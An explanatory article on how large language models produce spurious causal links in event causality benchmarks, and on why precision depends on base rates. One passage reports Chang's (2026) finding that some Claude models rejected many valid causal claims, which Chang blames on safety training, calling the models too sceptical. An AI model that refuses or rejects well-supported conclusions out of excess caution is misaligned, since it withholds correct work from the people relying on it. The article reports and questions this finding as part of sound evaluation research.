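# Spurious causal links from large language models, and when precision matters more than recall

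## How causal labelling works and how its errors are counted

Causal labelling means reading a text and marking which events or variables in it caused which others. Each mark is called a causal link. Analysts gather these links from news articles, scientific papers and web pages into networks of causes and effects. *Investigating Counterclaims in Causality Extraction from Text* (Hagen, Deckers and colleagues, 2025) lists healthcare, finance and risk management among the fields that use these networks to support decisions. Early systems used hand-written rules to look for words such as "because". Many researchers now use large language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text to answer written prompts.

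A model can assert a causal link that human readers do not find in the text, which is a spurious causal link, or it can miss a link that they do find. A model that answers "yes" more readily misses fewer links but asserts more spurious ones. In medicine and law, where someone may act on a false cause, there is an argument for conservative labelling, which means asserting a causal link only on strong evidence and otherwise answering "not causal" or "uncertain". Weighing that argument requires counts of both errors, and the same counts can look good or bad depending on which ratio a researcher reports.

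### The task

Event causality identification is the task of deciding whether one event mentioned in a text caused another. A single word, usually a verb or a noun, stands for each event. *A Survey of Event Causality Identification* (Cheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives this news sentence as an example: "A car bomb explosion in Algeria resulted in 11 deaths and 31 injuries." The pair "explosion" and "deaths" is causal, but "deaths" and "injuries" is not, because the bomb caused both and neither caused the other. Pairs like the second are easy to mislabel as causal, since two effects of one cause appear together, often next to a causal phrase.

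Cheng and colleagues count a pair of events as causal if at least one of three conditions holds: the first event comes earlier and enables or prevents the second, the second would not have occurred without the first, or the first makes the second certain. In the full task, the labeller also marks which event is the cause. Many tests of language models leave out the direction and use closed questions, which name two events and ask whether one caused the other. In open extraction, the model must instead find both the events and the causal links between them.

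Researchers score the model's answers against reference labels from human annotators. Those labels depend on where the annotators look for the cause. In the Algerian example, the writer states the causal link with the words "resulted in", but writers often only imply it. Caselli and Vossen (2017), in *The Event StoryLine Corpus*, discuss a report of an earthquake that left people trapped in collapsed buildings. No word in the report connects the earthquake to the collapse, or the collapse to the trapping, but readers easily infer both links, and the annotators marked both.

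A causal relation may also hold in the world regardless of what anyone has written about it. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) distinguishes general relations, such as smoking raising the risk of lung cancer, from particular ones, such as whether smoking caused one patient's cancer. A model that has learned the general relation may label smoking as the cause of a patient's cancer when the clinical note mentions both but never connects them.

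Writers can also be wrong. Hagen and colleagues give the example of the claim that sugar causes hyperactivity in children, which appears on many web pages but has since been refuted by research. A labeller who records that link has labelled the text correctly, even though the claim is false. Other pages may contain a denial of the link, or mention sugar and hyperactivity without relating them. Yes-or-no labels put both cases under "not causal", although only the denial is evidence against a causal link. Hagen and colleagues found that models trained without examples of denial tended to turn "A does not cause B" into "A causes B".

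Event causality identification scores the reading of the text. A spurious causal link is therefore one that the reference labels do not contain, and it may still be true of the world. (How far the labels themselves deserve trust is a separate matter.)

### The four outcomes and the usual measures

Every answer to a closed question has one of four outcomes:

- A true positive (TP) is a "yes" on a pair that the annotators marked causal.
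- A false positive (FP) is a "yes" on a pair that they marked non-causal.
- A false negative (FN) is a "no" on a causal pair.
- A true negative (TN) is a "no" on a non-causal pair.

*Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (Zhao and Yan, 2026) includes a typical false positive. In a news report, a lawyer argued that an actress should stay at a treatment centre until a judge approved her placement. Asked about "argued" and "approves", the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B answered that the argument caused the approval. The reference label is non-causal because the judge had not yet decided anything.

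Five measures follow from the four counts:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of asserted links that are correct.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of true links that the model asserts.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of non-causal pairs that the model correctly labels non-causal. One minus specificity is the false-positive rate.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
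- Mean accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2, the average of the accuracy on causal pairs and the accuracy on non-causal pairs.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. With a precision of 6.1% and a recall of 97.4%, F1 is 11.5%, while the ordinary average is about 52%. F1 does not include true negatives.

Mean accuracy is used because plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, misleads when one class is much larger than the other. If only 4 pairs in 100 are causal, a model that always answers "no" finds no causal links but still has a plain accuracy of 96%, while its mean accuracy is 50%. The two figures are easy to confuse in published tables. Zhao and Yan list 51.4% as the mean accuracy of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on one dataset. That number matches the plain accuracy in an earlier study, *Is ChatGPT a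 Good Causal Reasoner?* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2023), where recall of 94.7% and specificity of 41.4% give a mean accuracy of 68%.

### The causal hallucination rate

Gao and colleagues gave the name causal hallucination to a model's tendency to assert causal links whether or not they exist. Zhao and Yan proposed a number for it, the causal hallucination rate:

causal hallucination rate = accuracy on causal pairs − accuracy on non-causal pairs

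The causal hallucination rate is accuracy on causal pairs (recall) minus accuracy on non-causal pairs (specificity). A model that always answers "yes" has a recall of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so its rate is 100%. Zhao and Yan saw this when they ran an existing prompting method called Dr.ECI on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model answered "yes" to every pair, for a rate of 100% and a mean accuracy of 50%. A model that always answers "no" has a rate of −100%. Zhao and colleagues call a lean toward "no" causal neglect, and they report it for models of the Qwen family that did not infer a link even when the text gave enough evidence.

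The causal hallucination rate is easier to interpret when converted to a share of "yes" answers. In a test with equal numbers of causal and non-causal pairs, that share is the average of recall and the false-positive rate, which equals (1 + causal hallucination rate) / 2. A model with a rate of 58% would answer "yes" to 79% of the pairs, while a perfect labeller would answer "yes" to half.

The causal hallucination rate measures only a model's bias towards answering "yes" or "no". It is zero for a perfect labeller and also for a coin toss, which has recall and specificity of 50% each. The two differ in discrimination, which is how well a model tells causal from non-causal pairs, apart from how readily it answers "yes". Mean accuracy captures discrimination much better, at 100% for the perfect labeller and 50% for the coin toss. A change in prompt or training that brings the causal hallucination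 rate down to zero has made the model less biased towards one answer, but only a rise in mean accuracy shows that the model has also become better at the task.

### Why precision depends on the base rate

Recall and specificity each concern one class of pairs. Precision mixes the two classes, so it also depends on the base rate, the share of all the pairs examined that are truly causal. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and s for specificity. Out of all pairs, a share b is causal, and the model asserts r of those, which yields true links amounting to r × b. The remaining share, 1 − b, is non-causal, and the model wrongly asserts 1 − s of those. Hence:

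precision = (r × b) / (r × b + (1 − s) × (1 − b))

Causal-TimeBank, a set of labelled news articles, shows the effect at its most severe. Its usual test version holds 298 causal and 7,358 non-causal pairs, a base rate of 3.9%. On a sample from this dataset GPT-4 had a recall of 97.4% and a specificity of 39.1%, according to Gao and colleagues. Applied to the full set, those two rates give the following counts:

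| | Causal pairs (298) | Non-causal pairs (7,358) |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "yes" | about 290 true positives | about 4,480 false positives |
| Model answers "no" | about 8 false negatives | about 2,880 true negatives |

Precision is 290 / (290 + 4,480), or about 6%. Each correct link comes with some fifteen false ones.

The counts are a projection, because Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on only 1,000 pairs from each dataset. At this base rate, such a sample contains about 39 causal pairs, so one extra miss would lower recall by two and a half points. The specificity estimate is much more reliable because it is based on about 960 pairs, and low specificity is the main reason precision is so low. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only from 6.1% to 6.2%. At the same recall, the model would need a specificity of 96% to reach 50% precision and 99.6% to reach 90%.

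Odds make the reason plain:

odds that a "yes" is correct = b / (1 − b) × r / (1 − s)

Before the model answers, the odds that a pair from Causal-TimeBank is causal are about 1 to 25. A "yes" multiplies them by 97.4 / 60.9, or 1.6, which raises them to about 1 to 15. The answer carries some information, but causal pairs are so rare that a pair labelled causal is still probably not causal. Even a model with a false-positive rate of 10% would produce about 740 false links on this dataset, against at most 298 true ones.

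Removing a model's bias towards answering "yes" does not fix low precision either. A model with 60% recall and 60% specificity has a causal hallucination rate of zero, but its precision on Causal-TimeBank would be 5.7%, slightly lower than GPT-4's.

### Three datasets and their base rates

Most of the tests on event pairs use one or more of three datasets, which differ in what their makers counted as a causal link.

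Causal-TimeBank is a set of 183 news documents. Mirza and Tonelli (2014) marked 318 explicitly stated causal links in them for *An Analysis of Causality between Events and its Relation to Temporal Information*. They left out implied causes because these are often ambiguous and annotators would disagree about them. The guidelines, which Mirza, Sprugnoli and colleagues (2014) set out in *Annotating causality in the TempEval-3 corpus*, accept wording such as "because of" and "led to" but exclude "and", "after" and "when", even where a reader would infer a cause. *DAPrompt* (2023), a paper on a labelling method, counts 300 links within single sentences and 18 across sentences. Most tests use only the links within single sentences, hence the figure of about 298.

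EventStoryLine covers 258 news documents on 22 topics such as disasters, shootings and trials. Its links are much looser because Caselli and Vossen asked annotators to mark any event that helps to explain another. Only 117 of the links are explicit. In Zhao and Yan's test version, which includes only event pairs from the same sentence, 17.7% of the pairs are causal.

MAVEN-ERE is the largest, with 4,480 Wikipedia documents and 57,992 causal links. In *MAVEN-ERE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) marked an event as a cause if it made another inevitable, and as a precondition if the other would not have happened without it. Preconditions make up more than four fifths of the links. The base rate in Zhao and Yan's test version is 17.1%.

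These definitions affect the scoring. A "yes" for the earthquake and the collapsed buildings counts as a true positive under EventStoryLine's rules but as a false positive under Causal-TimeBank's.

The base rate also depends on how researchers form the pairs. For EventStoryLine, *Modeling Document-level Causal Structures for Event Causal Relation Identification* (Gao, Choubey and Huang, 2019) reports 1,770 causal pairs among 7,805 within sentences, or 23%, and 3,855 among 46,521 across sentences, or 8%. *ERGO* (2022), a paper on another labelling method, gives 62,774 pairs across sentences, which lowers the base rate to 6%. The table holds recall at 97.4% and specificity at 39.1% and changes only the base rate. Its last column gives the F1 of a model that labels every pair causal, which any useful labeller has to beat.

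| Pairs examined | Causal / all pairs | Base rate | Precision | F1 of always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-TimeBank, within sentences | 298 / 7,656 | 3.9% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| EventStoryLine, across sentences | 3,855 / 46,521 | 8.3% | 12.6% | 15.3% |
| MAVEN-ERE, within sentences | 3,359 / 19,642 | 17.1% | 24.8% | 29.2% |
| EventStoryLine, within sentences | 3,184 / 17,998 | 17.7% | 25.6% | 30.1% |

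The labeller's precision is four times as high in the last row as in the first, although its ability is the same. An F1 of 30% would be an achievement on Causal-TimeBank but not on EventStoryLine.

Some test designs artificially raise the base rate of causal pairs. For pairs across sentences, Zhao and Yan kept 3,000 causal pairs and drew 10,000 non-causal ones at random, so 23% of their test pairs are causal. On average, random drawing doesn't change specificity, mean accuracy or the causal hallucination rate, the measures that matter for their comparison. But precision measured on such a sample would be far higher than on ordinary documents.

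Precision is lower across a whole document than in any row of the table, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of events. An average Causal-TimeBank document mentions 37 events, which form about 670 pairs, but has fewer than two marked links. If a model labelled every pair with the recall and specificity above, it would produce roughly 240 false links for each correct one, though those rates may not hold for events that are farther apart in the text.

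## Tests that ask a model whether one thing caused another

Researchers test language models with two kinds of closed question. In one, they give the model a passage and ask whether one event in it caused another. In the other, they give only the names of two variables, such as a disease and a symptom, so the answer depends on what the model learned in training. With both kinds, most models' answers contain more causal links than the reference labels do, but how many more depends heavily on the model, the dataset and how the question is asked.

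### Event pairs within a sentence

Gao and colleagues ran the first large test in the spring of 2023. One of their sentences describes a woman who was suspended from her job at a food plant, came back with a gun, killed two women and injured a third. They asked whether there was a causal relationship between "suspended" and "injuring", and the reference answer is yes. They put such questions to text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, four successive OpenAI models. For comparison, they fine-tuned (further trained) two much smaller and older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on labelled pairs from each dataset.

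GPT-4 had high recall and low precision on all three datasets. Its recall on Causal-TimeBank, EventStoryLine and MAVEN-ERE was 97.4%, 94.7% and 92.4% respectively, and its precision was 6.1%, 27.2% and 22.5%. RoBERTa missed many more links, with recall between 61% and 75%, but its precision was higher, at 39.9%, 42.1% and 52.8%. It also had a higher F1 than GPT-4 on all three datasets.

The comparison on Causal-TimeBank is doubtful. Gao and colleagues also report that RoBERTa classified 62.3% of the causal pairs and 86.4% of the non-causal pairs correctly. Because only 3.9% of the pairs in that dataset are causal, these accuracies imply a precision of about 16%, far below the published 39.9%. The published figure may come from a test with fewer non-causal pairs. At 16%, RoBERTa is still more precise than GPT-4, but by a much smaller margin.

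The fine-tuned models also lead partly because they answer "no" more often. On EventStoryLine, BERT, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 were about equally good at telling causal from non-causal pairs, with mean accuracies of 71.6%, 71.1% and 68.1%, but BERT had learned from its training data that most pairs are non-causal. On MAVEN-ERE, RoBERTa was clearly better than GPT-4 at telling the pairs apart, with a mean accuracy of 82% against 63%.

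Zhao and Yan published scores for newer and smaller models on EventStoryLine in 2026. They report the causal hallucination rate and the mean accuracy. Adding half the rate to the mean accuracy gives recall, and subtracting it gives specificity. Alongside the 2023 results, the table shows their scores for models with no correction for causal hallucination.

| Model | Source | Recall | Specificity | Causal hallucination rate | Mean accuracy |
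|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | Gao and colleagues | 59.5% | 83.6% | −24 | 71.6% |
| text-davinci-002 | Gao and colleagues | 80.0% | 43.1% | 37 | 61.6% |
| text-davinci-003 | Gao and colleagues | 74.4% | 67.7% | 7 | 71.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Gao and colleagues | 80.2% | 54.4% | 26 | 67.3% |
| GPT-4 | Gao and colleagues | 94.7% | 41.4% | 53 | 68.1% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Zhao and Yan | 89.3% | 28.7% | 61 | 59.0% |
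| Qwen3-30B | Zhao and Yan | 88.9% | 28.6% | 60 | 58.8% |
| Llama3.2-1B | Zhao and Yan | 93.8% | 17.4% | 76 | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Zhao and Yan | 94.7% | 11.2% | 84 | 53.0% |

The table omits Zhao and Yan's entry for GPT-4, which appears to repeat the 2023 results. The newest model listed is Qwen3-30B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. It labeled 71% of the non-causal pairs causal. If 17.7% of pairs are causal, as in Zhao and Yan's version of EventStoryLine, its precision is 21%, about three points higher than that of a program that labels every pair causal. The two smallest models hardly distinguished causal from non-causal pairs. They did no better on the other datasets. Qwen2.5-1.5B labeled 85% of non-causal pairs causal on both Causal-TimeBank and MAVEN-ERE, with mean accuracies of 52% and 53%.

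Rows from different papers are only loosely comparable. Zhao and Yan also tested GPT-3.5 and obtained a rate of 43, compared with 26 from Gao and colleagues' figures. Recall was about the same, at 79% and 80%, but specificity was 36% in one paper and 54% in the other. A difference in wording, model version or choice of pairs was evidently enough to change specificity by almost 20 points.

In *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation*, Zeng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested several stronger models as baselines for their own method. They asked about each pair of events twice, once in each order, and counted a link only if both answers agreed on which event was the cause. This rule should remove some careless "yes" answers. The table gives precision and then recall for the plain question.

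| Model | Causal-TimeBank, within sentences | EventStoryLine, within sentences | EventStoryLine, across sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.4% / 77.8% | 31.1% / 64.7% | 4.9% / 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.3% / 71.0% | 34.0% / 95.0% | 13.5% / 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.5% / 69.8% | 36.6% / 62.3% | 17.9% / 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.2% / 76.0% | 22.7% / 90.0% | 17.2% / 65.8% |

Recall is far above precision in every cell. On Causal-TimeBank, all four models had at least twice the precision that GPT-4 had in 2023, though the stricter rule may account for some of that. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, did best there and worst on EventStoryLine within sentences. At the usual base rates, its scores imply that it said "yes" to roughly 8% of the non-causal pairs in Causal-TimeBank and 66% of those in EventStoryLine. Long reasoning therefore did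 not remove the bias in general. The gap between the datasets also makes the result from any one of them a poor guide to a model's overall error rate.

### What multiple-choice tests hid

Language models had looked much better at causal reasoning in earlier evaluations, many of which used multiple-choice questions. In COPA, a set of 1,000 questions about everyday life, the model is given an event and must choose which of two options is its cause or its effect. For the event "The man fell unconscious", the options might be that an assailant struck the man in the head or that the assailant took his wallet. GPT-4 answered 98.1% of the questions correctly in COPA and 84.5% in e-CARE, a larger set that requires more specialised knowledge.

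Gao and colleagues then split each question into two yes-or-no questions, one for each option. On COPA, GPT-4 answered "yes" for 97.9% of the correct options and 61.5% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy fell from 98.1% on the original questions to 68.2%, although guessing would score 50% in either format.

The two results are compatible because a multiple-choice question only requires the model to rank the options. Suppose a model rates the blow to the head as very likely to be the cause and the theft as fairly likely. It will pick the blow when it has to choose, but answer "yes" to both when asked about them separately. A high multiple-choice score is good evidence that the model can discriminate between options, but it doesn't show where the model draws the line between "yes" and "no". Someone labelling a document has no paired alternative to compare with, so that line determines how many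 false links go into the network.

Multiple-choice scores also hid a large shift between model versions. On e-CARE, text-davinci-002 scored 78.4% in multiple choice and GPT-4 scored 84.5%. In the closed questions, text-davinci-002 accepted only 18.5% of the true causes and effects and rejected 95.2% of the false ones, which gave it a causal hallucination rate of −77. GPT-4's rate on the same items was +27. OpenAI's later models had moved from a strong bias towards "no" to a bias towards "yes".

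Gao and colleagues raised a similar objection to a widely cited accuracy of 97% on causal questions. That test used 583 pairs already known to be causal and asked only which member of each pair was the cause, so a model's tendency to infer causal links where none exist would not lower its score.

### Event pairs across whole articles

An event and its cause often appear in different sentences. In *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test from EventStoryLine. The model reads up to 1,000 words of news and answers a closed question about two marked events. Half of the pairs are causal. They varied the length of the text, the number of events in it and the distance between the two events, changing one at a time while keeping the other two within the same ranges. Each group had between 240 and 800 pairs.

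The next table gives the causal hallucination rate for texts of three lengths. The fourth model, Dsk-R1-Qwen-14B in the paper's abbreviation, is a version of Qwen2.5-14B that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Under 300 words | 300–600 words | 600–1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +4 | +20 | +47 |
| Llama3.1-8B | −8 | +8 | +29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −27 | +14 | +20 |
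| Dsk-R1-Qwen-14B | +36 | +42 | +45 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −42 | −6 | +9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −49 | −23 | −12 |

These models have different biases. In every group, Qwen2.5-14B leaned towards "no", often replying that the context was too limited to decide, while the imitation of DeepSeek-R1 built on Qwen2.5-14B leaned towards "yes". DeepSeek-R1 itself, which Zhao, Li and colleagues ran only on the shortest texts, had a rate of +30 and an accuracy of 68%.

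All six models shifted towards "yes" as the texts grew longer. More events in the text shifted answers towards "no". Between articles with fewer than 20 events and articles with 40 to 60, GPT-3.5's score fell from +41 to +18 and Qwen2.5-14B's from −1 to −61. Every model also shifted towards "no" when the two events were more than 200 words apart, compared with events within 50 words of each other. A system that uses one model to label a mixed collection of documents could therefore produce too many links in some documents and too few in others.

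Being less biased did not make the models accurate. Qwen2.5-14B was almost perfectly neutral on texts with few events but got 26% of the pairs wrong. Accuracy ranged from 53% to 78% across all models and groups, where guessing would score 50%.

Llama3.1-8B had a rate of +61 on single sentences in Zhao and Yan's test, but here it ranged from −9 to +30, so the lean towards "yes" depends partly on the test. Precision is even less stable. Zhao, Li and colleagues measured a precision of 78.5% for GPT-3.5 on EventStoryLine pairs within sentences, while Gao and colleagues reported 27.6% at nearly the same recall. If the 78.5% was measured on an equal mix of causal and non-causal pairs, much of the difference comes from the mix, because the recall and specificity Gao and colleagues found would give a precision of 64% on such a mix. The remaining fifteen points would have to come from the prompt,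 the model version or the selection of pairs.

### Named variables without a text

A model can also answer from general knowledge, without a passage to read. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this type, with about 2.5 million questions. The test used causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are in the graph. For example, a graph of viral exposure, infection and a positive test has no arrow from exposure to the positive test, because exposure causes it only through infection. Programs that infer such graphs from data sometimes start from a language model's answers, and false arrows can cause errors in their results.

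Kumar and colleagues tested 12 models with publicly downloadable weights, seven small (4 to 14 billion parameters) and five large (31 to 72 billion). They used six published graphs as reference labels and asked about every ordered pair of variables, so "A causes B" and "B causes A" were separate questions. They used five prompts per model, ranging from bare variable names to definitions with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The table averages over models and prompts and gives the small models' figure first.

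| Graph and subject | Links / ordered pairs | Base rate | Precision, small / large | Recall, small / large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsiaM, lung disease | 8 / 42 | 19.0% | 41.5% / 60.8% | 70.7% / 83.0% |
| River Status, ecology | 25 / 210 | 11.9% | 19.8% / 21.6% | 59.2% / 59.7% |
| COVID, vaccine risks | 26 / 380 | 6.8% | 26.1% / 41.2% | 44.3% / 54.5% |
| Coal Gasifier, industrial risk | 39 / 1,482 | 2.6% | 4.9% / 6.9% | 42.8% / 50.5% |
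| Hepar2, liver disease | 123 / 4,830 | 2.5% | 6.2% / 8.6% | 54.6% / 59.3% |
| Munin1, muscle and nerve tests | 273 / 34,410 | 0.8% | 1.8% / 1.8% | 46.8% / 48.0% |

After averaging over prompts, recall exceeded precision in 68 of the 72 combinations of model and graph. Recall is the number of correct links divided by the number of true links, and precision is the same number divided by the number of asserted links, so recall is higher exactly when the model asserts more links than exist. Where true links are rare, a model can do this while answering "yes" to only a small share of pairs. On Munin1, 1 pair in 100 would be enough.

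Over all graphs, models and prompts, these models asserted a link for about 29% of the pairs without one, so the result does not mean that they said "yes" most of the time. Their specificity of 71% was much better than GPT-4's 41% on EventStoryLine. They also missed about half of the true links in the three largest graphs. On Munin1 the causal hallucination rate would be clearly negative, although more than 98% of the asserted links were false.

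The base rate also explains much of the fall in precision from the small graphs to the large ones. The large models' precision was 1.8 times the base rate on River Status and 2.3 times on Munin1, so relative to the base rate they did slightly better on Munin1, even though their precision there was very low. The ratio was unusually high on COVID, at six times the base rate. Kumar and colleagues suggest that familiar public-health concepts helped there, even though the variables have code-like names.

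### Confusing related variables with direct causes

Kumar and colleagues argue that the models often detect that two variables are causally related but not whether the link is direct or which way it runs. This error would lower precision without lowering recall. If A causes B and B causes C, for example, there are six ordered pairs of variables but only two direct links. A model that outputs "yes" whenever two variables are related will do so for all six pairs, giving 100% recall and 33% precision. In a chain of n variables, n − 1 of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs are direct links, so the model's precision is 1/n. With ten variables, precision is 10% and recall is still 100%.

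If models behave in this way, their false positives should be most common for pairs that are related. Kumar and colleagues divided the pairs without a link into three types to check:

| Type of pair, when asked whether A causes B | Share wrongly labelled causal | Number of false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed: B directly causes A | 36.0% | 10,644 |
| Indirect: A causes B only through other variables | 40.0% | 64,568 |
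| All other pairs without a link | 28.2% | 637,205 |

The rates are higher for reversed and indirect pairs, as expected from the argument. Because of its size, Munin1 supplies about 84% of the pooled questions, so the percentages mainly describe that graph. However, indirect pairs had higher rates than other pairs in all six graphs, and reversed pairs did in five.

About 89% of the false positives are on pairs that are neither reversed nor indirect. If the models had been no worse on reversed and indirect pairs than on the rest, there would have been only about 3% fewer false positives. Some of the other pairs are also related, such as two symptoms of the same disease, but the published breakdown does not separate them from unconnected pairs. Confusing "related" with "directly causes" may therefore explain more than 3% of the errors, but how much more is unknown.

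The wording of the questions probably raised the rate for indirect pairs. Four of the five prompt templates include the question "does A cause B?" and use the word "directly" only in the request for a confidence score or in worked examples. The plain step-by-step template never uses it. In ordinary English, viral exposure causes positive tests, so "yes" is a reasonable answer. One worked example labels ultraviolet radiation as a cause of skin cancer and explains that it works through DNA mutations, which is an indirect route. The wording cannot explain the reversed pairs, because a positive test does not cause an infection, even indirectly.

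The reference graphs are also somewhat uncertain. Each comes from one published model of its subject, whose makers chose which variables to include and how finely to divide the causes. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that some links missing from a graph may still be plausible.

### Larger models and a third answer

The large models had a higher mean F1 than the small ones on five of the six graphs. The gains were big on AsiaM (0.48 to 0.68) and COVID (0.28 to 0.40) and small on the other three. On Munin1, both groups scored 0.03.

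The AsiaM gain may partly reflect memory. Kumar and colleagues gave each model a graph's source and a general description and asked it to reproduce the variables. Five models, including four of the five large ones, came close enough to suggest that they had seen AsiaM in training. When the researchers then asked for the links, Llama-3.3-70B rebuilt the graph with a single error. No model came that close to reproducing the variables of any other graph, so neither the low precision elsewhere nor the COVID gain depends on AsiaM. The COVID gain is the better evidence that size helps. Gemma-4-31B, a 2026 Google model and one of the newest in the test, did best on COVID, with a recall of 80% and a precision of 35%.

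Separate questions about each direction allow a model to answer "yes" to both, which cannot be right in these graphs. Kumar and colleagues therefore had four models, tested on four graphs, choose between "A directly causes B", "B directly causes A" and "no direct link". These options also made it clear that the question was about direct causes.

The effect varied from one model to the next:

| Model | Precision, yes/no → three-way | Recall, yes/no → three-way |
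|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.9% → 12.4% | 57.0% → 67.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 17.7% → 18.7% | 81.6% → 71.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.2% → 15.2% | 7.6% → 79.5% |

The fourth model, Phi-4, improved in both recall (from 42% to 63%) and F1 (from 0.23 to 0.30). Only Gemma-4-31B answered slightly more cautiously and also produced a more accurate graph overall.

Llama-3.3-70B's results changed the most between formats. With yes-or-no questions and variable definitions, it reported so few links that it missed 92% of the true ones. In the three-way format it found most of them, but on Munin1 it also chose a direction for 91% of the pairs with no link, compared with the 67% expected from random guessing. Having two causal answers and only one non-causal answer may itself have biased the model toward reporting a link. On Munin1, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-4B never correctly identified a link that ran from the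 second variable listed to the first, which suggests that the order of the variables influenced the choice of direction.

These results are evidence against the idea that the yes-or-no format creates the spurious links. They also show that a model's apparent caution can disappear when the same question is asked in a different format.

### Choosing confounders for a drug trial

Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, tested whether language models can identify confounders, which are variables that influence both a treatment and an outcome and so create a misleading association between them. They used the Coronary Drug Project, a trial in men who had survived heart attacks. In the placebo group, patients who took their pills regularly died at a lower rate than those who did not. A placebo should not have that effect, so researchers have spent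 decades working out which differences between the patients explain it. Huntington-Klein and Murray used these researchers' published lists as a reference for 172 variables.

In late 2024, they asked GPT-4o, o1-preview (an early OpenAI reasoning model) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about each variable, either directly, asking whether it was a confounder, or indirectly, asking separately about its relation to taking the pills and to mortality. With the indirect prompt, Claude labelled as confounders 80–86% of the variables that experts had selected, but also 65–74% of those they had rejected. At those rates, a "yes" multiplies the odds that a variable is a confounder by only 1.1 to 1.3, so it gives hardly any information. A "yes" from Qwen3-30B on EventStoryLine was about as informative.

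The scoring made the indirect results look more extreme. Huntington-Klein and Murray counted a variable as related if the model's answer was either that it had a causal effect or that it was statistically associated without any causal link. Part of the high rate therefore comes from correct answers that there was an association but no causal link.

The direct prompt avoids this problem but still gave poor results. All three models were more likely to accept variables that experts had considered and dropped than variables the experts had added. Their answers were also unstable. Moving the option "Not sure" from the end of the list to the beginning changed the pattern of answers for 37% of the variables with Claude and 66% with GPT-4o. For 16% of the variables, GPT-4o went from calling them confounders in none of ten repetitions to all ten, or the reverse, when the option moved.

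The reference list also has some doubtful entries. For example, it lists cigarette smoking as an accepted confounder but treats the number of cigarettes smoked per day as a non-confounder. A few such entries could not produce an error rate of 65–74%, but they mean that not every disagreement with the list is the model's mistake.

### The newest models

A January 2026 test suggests the opposite. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) wrote short scenarios that each contain a causal claim and asked models whether the claim was justified. Many of the unjustified claims rest on a standard error, such as ignoring a confounder. The simplest level has 50 justified and 50 unjustified claims.

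| Model | Recall (valid claims accepted) | Specificity (invalid claims rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 96% |

The main error here was rejecting valid links. Chang blames safety training for making some models too sceptical, but that explanation is untested because the experiment did not compare models with and without such training.

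GPT-5.2, the most recent leading model in any of these closed-question tests, made no false positives at this level. But neither did GPT-3.5, which accepted 46% of the non-causal pairs in EventStoryLine in 2023. The scenarios are evidently much easier to reject than ordinary pairs of events from a news report, so GPT-5.2's score isn't evidence that newer models no longer have the problem.

The sample is also too small to show how well GPT-5.2 would perform where causal links are rare. With no errors in 50 trials, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 7%. At Causal-TimeBank's base rate, a model with 90% recall and a 7% false-positive rate would have precision of about 34%.

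On event pairs in text, the newest models with published results are Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-nano, all from 2025. The evidence on named variables extends into 2026 with Gemma 4, but only in versions small enough to download. Zhao, Yan and Hu observe in their survey that many studies cover only OpenAI's models or a handful of others, which makes it hard to generalise when one family tends to answer "yes" and another "no". There appears to be no comparable test of the leading proprietary models of 2026, so their false-positive rate on ordinary event pairs and the direction of their bias are unknown.

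## Tests in which the model must find the causal links itself

In open extraction, where the model writes its own list of causes and effects, its errors tend to be the opposite of those it makes on closed questions. Recent models leave out most of the reference links. How many of the links they list are false depends heavily on what a researcher accepts as support for a link.

### Rebuilding the diagrams in academic papers

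*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) tests models on ReCITE, which is made from 292 academic papers that each contain a causal loop diagram. Arrows in these diagrams run from causes to effects and often form circles. Saklad and colleagues removed each diagram and direct references to it, then asked models to rebuild it from the remaining text. The average paper has about 40,000 characters and a diagram with 25 variables and 37 links. They told the models how many variables to use, because a diagram can show the same system in more or less detail. Another language model, DeepSeek v3.2, judged the results.

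The table gives precision and then recall for the links, scored in three ways. The newest models date from late 2025.

| Model | Main scoring | Diagram only | Variable names supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% / 31% | 35% / 28% | 58% / 54% |
| GPT 5.2 | 80% / 31% | 26% / 29% | 54% / 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% / 28% | 32% / 27% | 57% / 53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 81% / 27% | 30% / 25% | 52% / 51% |
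| Gemini 3 Flash | 82% / 26% | 28% / 24% | 55% / 53% |
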